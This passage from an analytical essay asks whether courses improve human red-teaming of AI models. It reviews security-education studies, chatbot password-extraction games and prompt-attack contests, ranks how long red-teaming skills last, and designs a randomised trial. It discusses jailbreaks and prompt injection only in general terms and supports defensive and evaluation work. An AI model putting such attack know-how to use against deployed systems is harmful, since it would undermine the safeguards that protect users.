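All 31 exercises gave students practice in attacking something. In 19 of them, feedback mostly consisted of checking whether the student had submitted the right flag, the token that proves an attack worked. Ten others had a few challenges in which students got feedback when they were on the right track. Thirty exercises taught how to use a technique, but only six covered when to use it and five covered why. Only nine included any challenges as complex as real software.

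These gaps could make it hard for students to apply what they learn to a new target, but the researchers recorded only whether each feature was present and did not measure learning. The principles they used come from education in general and from subjects such as programming, and there is little evidence for them specific to security.

A game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot gives practice in only part of red-teaming. The organisers have already chosen the harm, and players know they have succeeded when they get the password, so they practise causing a failure but not deciding which failures to look for or recognising one. They also know that a solution exists, whereas a red-teamer testing a real product doesn't know whether there is anything left to find.

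*HackEd* suggests asking students to predict what an attack will do before they run it and to explain afterwards why it worked. A red-teaming course could easily do both, but someone would have to read the explanations. When Nangia and colleagues asked workers to explain their questions, about half of the explanations they sampled were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial.

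Exercises can also fail because people quit before finishing them. Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues, in *I'm trying to learn... and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, studied 37 beginners as they tried to exploit 51 vulnerable programs. They note that beginners often become frustrated and quit, despite plentiful online help. A study that tests only the people who finish an exercise will therefore overstate the exercise's effectiveness.

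### A course without a comparison group

The students who explored the medical records system OpenMRS, in the comparison with scripted testing described earlier, were at the end of a graduate course on software security. Elder, Shu and colleagues (2021) report in *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* that the students had already worked in teams to write test cases based on a security standard, run automated tools and repair a weakness. When they then explored the system alone, they found a median of 2.47 weaknesses an hour, a higher rate than with any other method they had used. Only eight of the 59 who answered a survey had taken a security or privacy course before.

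The result is encouraging for students with so little background, and better than their teachers had expected. But nobody measured how many weaknesses they could have found in the first week, or how many an untrained group would have found. The students' earlier work on OpenMRS probably helped too, and many of the weaknesses they found were of a single type.

The rates for the other assignments don't show steady improvement either. Students found fewer weaknesses per hour with the methods they used in the middle of the course than with those they used at the start. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that the rates depend on the method as well as the teaching, and that they did not run a formal experiment.

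Such a course would be more informative if half the students explored system A in the first week and system B in the last, and the other half did the reverse, with neither system appearing in the lessons. Any difference in difficulty between the systems would then cancel out. Some students would improve anyway through practice or other courses, so an untrained group would still be useful.

Many of the students' reports in the course were not detailed enough, even though the instructions for each assignment asked for steps that anyone could repeat and an earlier course should have taught students to write them. A red-teaming course probably needs to teach reporting separately and grade it.

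Elder and colleagues cite two studies of contests in which students build software and attack each other's. In one, students who had taken an online security course did better than those who had not. In the other, the course had no apparent effect on whether students introduced weaknesses into their software. Both results mainly concern writing secure software, which may take different skills from attacking it.

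### Novices and intermediates

*REVERSIM* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different amounts of knowledge on a simplified version of hardware reverse engineering, or working out how a chip functions. Participants saw a circuit diagram and had to set the switches so that every lamp lit and no current reached the danger signs. The 99 novices solved an average of 4.5 of the 12 tasks at the first attempt, while 47 people with intermediate knowledge solved 8.8.

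Training may not explain the whole difference. The novices were paid members of an online research panel, with an average age of 38. The intermediates were unpaid, mostly computer science students and people attending a specialist workshop, with an average age of 27. Among the novices, those who scored higher on a test of mental speed tended to solve more tasks (a rank correlation of about 0.38). If the intermediates were quicker thinkers to begin with, they would have had an advantage even without training. The intermediates were also more likely to drop out (23% compared with 9%), and most of their dropouts left during the tasks. If the people who left were struggling, the intermediates' average is too high.

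The two hardest kinds of task suggest a limit to what experience provides. One involved large circuits, and the other involved medium-sized circuits with a disguised component.

| Solved at first attempt | Novices | Intermediates |
|---|---|---|
| Large circuits | 23% to 36% | 70% to 77% |
| Circuits with a disguised component | 19% to 34% | 53% to 58% |

The intermediates' lead, calculated from the middle of each range, falls from about 1.9 points on the log-odds scale to about 1.2. Becker and colleagues suggest that intermediates recognise familiar patterns, which helps only when a circuit follows them. This explanation is tentative because only two tasks had disguised components, but it fits the GPT-3.5 experiment, in which self-described experts mostly imitated known jailbreaks. A course that teaches patterns should probably include some targets on which they fail.

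Becker and colleagues also found that performance on an early test predicted later success. Novices who needed more than three attempts to pass four very easy qualifying tasks later solved 2.5 of the 12 main tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.5 for the others. An organiser with few training places could use a short trial task to choose trainees, but would then have to avoid crediting the course with success that came from selecting stronger novices.

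### Learning curves in public games

Public prompt-attack games have thousands of players and keep detailed records that may help researchers study learning, but completion rates can't show whether players improved. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, about 98% of active participants solved the first task and 34% solved the last, which indicates how hard those tasks were.

Rising difficulty can hide learning. Suppose a player's skill increases from 0 to 1 on the Rasch scale during a game, while task difficulty increases from −1 to 2. The player's chance of success falls from 73% to 27% despite the improvement. Conversely, if weak players drop out, the average success rate rises even if nobody has learned anything.

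To measure learning, a game would have to give players tasks in random order and track each player separately. It would also have to keep some tasks secret, since players share solutions online. The improvement Kim and colleagues saw within a single session may show how quickly people get used to a target rather than whether they become better red-teamers.

### When to trust a red-teamer's intuition

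Experienced red-teamers often say they can sense when a model is about to fail. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, agreed on two conditions for relying on it. The environment must be regular enough for the available clues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick feedback.

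Red-teaming meets the conditions for developing reliable intuition for only some judgements. A red-teamer who expects a refusal finds out within seconds whether they were right, and can make hundreds of such predictions in a week. Their intuition about how one model responds could therefore become quite good, at least until a new model replaces it. Feedback on severity is slower and less reliable, because it depends on a judge and may never reach the red-teamer. Red-teamers who feel that there is nothing left to find usually get no feedback on that judgement, because they don't learn of a missed failure unless somebody else reports it. The professional software testers in Basili and Selby's experiment greatly overestimated the share of faults they had found. A trainer can provide this feedback by seeding failures and revealing them after the session.

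Well-defended targets are also hard to learn from. Suppose one technique works twice as often as another. If the success rates are 20% and 40%, a red-teamer needs about 80 independent attempts with each technique to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 0.5% and 1%, that rises to about 4,700 attempts with each. Someone who practises only on the most robust models will see so few successes that they may credit techniques that worked by chance. It makes more sense to start with a target that can be broken fairly often and move to harder ones later.

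### Skills that should outlast a model

A red-teaming skill should remain useful for as long as the thing it depends on stays the same. Nobody has measured how long these skills last, but we can use this principle to rank them roughly by how long they should last.

| Skill | What it depends on | When it would lose its value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which harms to test | The product's users and what they do with it | When the product or its users change |
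| Writing a report that others can reproduce | What developers need in order to repair a failure | Hardly ever |
| Rerunning attacks to estimate how often they work | Replies that vary from run to run | If models became fully predictable |
| Tracing how outside text reaches an AI agent | How developers connect models to tools | When they adopt a very different design |
| Sensing when a model will give way | One model's habits | Partly with each new model |
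| Knowing particular prompts that work | Gaps in current defences | Often with the next update |

The last row has the most evidence, since none of the human-written attacks from the 2025 contest worked on GPT-5.6. A course may still need to teach particular attacks, because beginners need something to try and old attacks often work on weaker products. But if each new model blocked half of the attacks that still worked, only an eighth of those taught in a course would work after three models.

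A general procedure won't replace that list by itself, because the experts in Votipka's interviews stood out mainly for the variety of weaknesses they had encountered. A course meant to stay useful for more than a year could therefore show students many kinds of failure in many kinds of product and have them work out what the examples have in common.

### What current courses offer

On October 15, 2026, the security company SpecterOps launched a course with OpenAI called *Adversary Intelligence: LLM Tradecraft*. *SpecterOps & OpenAI launch AI security training course* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes eight hours of material, with practical exercises, for people who already work in security. The course covers how AI systems work and where they fail, attacks such as prompt injections and jailbreaks, and the use of AI for defense. Participants get 30 days of access to the material and to Codex, OpenAI's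 coding agent.

These are sensible subjects, and the exercises let people practise, but Lagonsin mentions no exam and no measurement of whether participants find more failures afterwards. The company's stated purpose is to close the gap between using AI and understanding it, but someone could understand AI systems much better after eight hours and still find no more failures.

The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security organisation OWASP, divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the places where a system can be attacked, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. It covers AI agents as well as models, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes. The phases would make a good outline for a course, since they include the planning and reporting that password games omit, but reading a correct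 description of good practice may not make people better at it.

Employers should therefore ask what someone had to do to earn a certificate, since it may mean only that they finished the course. If they also had to pass a practical exam, the pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have passed before the course. An exam as easy as the first task in the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues studied would certify almost everyone, although the 98% success rate on that task excludes people who registered but solved nothing. Passing a demanding exam on an unfamiliar target would show that a graduate is skilled, which may be all an employer needs to know. Showing that the course produced the skill would require comparing graduates with people who had not taken it.

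### A trial that would answer the question

Researchers could recruit people with some interest in security but little experience attacking AI, and randomly assign half to an eight-hour course. The other half would spend eight hours attacking the same practice targets without teaching. Otherwise, the trained group might do better only because it had spent more time with AI models.

Afterwards, everyone would get three hours with a product that had not appeared in the course. Both groups should have the same tools, including any AI assistant that comes with the course, and the same written brief. In the code-review experiment described earlier, a single instruction to focus on security made a large difference, so the course should have to improve on what a brief alone achieves. A participant would succeed by finding at least one serious failure that recurs when someone else reruns the attack.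 The judges would not know which group each report came from.

Suppose 30% of the untrained group would succeed, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 45%. With the usual 5% limit on false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives 7.84 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 people per group. With only 20 per group, the trial would have about one chance in six of detecting the same effect, so finding no difference would tell us very little. Detecting an increase from 30% to 35% would take about 1,370 people per group.

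The formula assumes one independent result per person. If people work in teams, each team counts once, so the trial would need 160 teams per group. Testing each person on several targets reduces the number of people needed, but less than proportionally, because someone who succeeds on one target is more likely to succeed on another. If results on four targets correlate at 0.3, the trial needs 160 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4, or about 76 people per group.

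Paying 320 participants $50 an hour for 11 hours would cost $176,000, not counting the course and the judges. That is less than the prize fund for Gray Swan's relaunched contest. A contest organiser could run the trial for less by offering a free course to a random half of the people who register. But only 43% of those who registered for the HackerOne contest solved anything. If a similar share took part and everyone who registered stayed in the analysis, the success rates would fall to about 13% and 19%, and the trial would need about 500 people per group. It would be better to choose at random who gets the course only after people have solved an easy first task.

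The researchers should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who drop out, so that a course can't look effective just because its weakest students left. They should also invite both groups back a year later to test a newer model. If the trained group's lead had disappeared by then, an employer would know to budget for a course every year.
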